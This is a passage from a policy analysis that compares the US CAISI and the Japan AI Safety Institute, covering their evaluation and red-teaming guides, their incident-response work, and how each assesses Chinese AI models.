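Evaluating Chinese models can displace some testing of American ones if the budget doesn't grow, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a team has time for ten thorough evaluations a year and has spent them all on American models. If the government then asks for four evaluations of Chinese models, the team can do only six of American ones. CAISI's small budget makes this a real concern, though its more than 40 completed evaluations suggest that testing of American models had not collapsed by May.

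Neglect explains more from August onwards. CAISI had no permanent director, none of its teams was hiring, and it published no more evaluations of either Chinese or American models. The October guidance shows that its staff could still complete a substantial project, but they produced it with two larger agencies and it required no new model evaluations.

A fourth possibility is that CAISI went on testing but sent its results only to officials. That would be consistent with the reported link to the White House and the government's interest in classified benchmarks. Public evidence cannot rule this out, but the departures and lack of hiring make it unlikely that CAISI was doing as much as before. A company deciding whether to use Zhipu's newest model has no new CAISI report to read, whether the reason is neglect or secrecy.

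### J-AISI's guides

J-AISI's tasks include nothing comparable to CAISI's instructions on adversaries. Its role is advisory, and because 15 ministries and organisations founded it, one minister would have more difficulty turning it towards a single political aim than Lutnick had redirecting CAISI. It is still part of the government, not an independent check on it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's factsheet, which covers developments up to 13 March 2026, lists the institute's 2024 guides to evaluation and red teaming. These are instructions for testers that a company could apply to Claude, DeepSeek or its own model, whereas CAISI's reports score named products. The factsheet surveys rules and institutions, so it would not necessarily include the results of individual tests.

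It also describes an approach that relies on developers' own accounts. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began during Japan's presidency in 2023, developers can fill in a questionnaire about how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. By March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted answers, nine of them Japanese companies. The questionnaire treats developers from every country alike, but a company's description of its own safeguards is much weaker evidence than a test. DeepSeek could report that it takes jailbreaking seriously, and readers couldn't tell from its answers how badly R1-0528 did in CAISI's jailbreaking test.

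J-AISI and CAISI were both doing ordinary safety work on AI incidents. A J-AISI paper on incident response is written for organisations that deploy AI, including their senior managers and security teams, and for policymakers. It explains why they should prepare for incidents and what they should consider, but doesn't prescribe a list of best practices. NIST's slides for its May 2026 workshop listed a J-AISI document on incident response among existing resources.

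### J-AISI and Chinese models

J-AISI issued neither of the February 2025 notices on DeepSeek, and the second referred ministries to other bodies for advice. J-AISI may still have helped privately. The government's warnings dealt only with data, although it already had a method for testing R1's behavior in the red-teaming guide J-AISI had published the year before.

Japan's clearest plan to test foreign models for political content is the Digital Agency's check of the models it tries on Gennai. The check is meant to help choose tools for officials, and Gennai's lists of models have included no Chinese ones, so it hardly counts as assessing a rival.

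Japan's concerns moved closer to national security in 2026, but the reason was an American model. In June the government published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, about six months after adopting the first version. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, relaying the news agency Jiji, reports that the draft warned of a growing risk of cyberattacks using AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. It also wanted to support technology for detecting AI-generated content as part of its work against disinformation from any country.

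If cooperation with developers gave J-AISI access to new models before release, it would be doing what CAISI does under its agreements with American companies. That would expand J-AISI's role in safety testing without making it an assessor of China. Japan would have a practical reason to want early access, because Japanese banks, for example, need to fix their software before criminals get a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

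If J-AISI becomes involved in assessing Chinese models, it is more likely to do so by working with foreign agencies. In their joint work on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published hacking results but no price comparison, download counts or political scores, so a partner can share in the safety testing without taking on the rest of CAISI's agenda. J-AISI could contribute tests in Japanese.

Japan could also rely on American results, but it would depend on which questions CAISI chose and whether it was willing to publish. From August 2026, Japan would have had no new evaluations to use. Anything CAISI shared privately might help ministries but not the companies that buy AI products.

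J-AISI's guides and work on incidents are what one would expect from a general safety institute, so it would be inaccurate to say that national-security assessment has replaced its safety work. It may add such assessments if the cooperation in the revised plan leads to joint tests. The charge of neglect is partly fair, but it applies more to the government than to the institute. Japan's notices and procurement rules give companies little information about how Chinese models behave. A Japanese firm considering Rakuten AI 3.0 that wanted to know how easily an attacker could hijack it would have to start from CAISI's report on DeepSeek and guess how much Rakuten's own training had changed.
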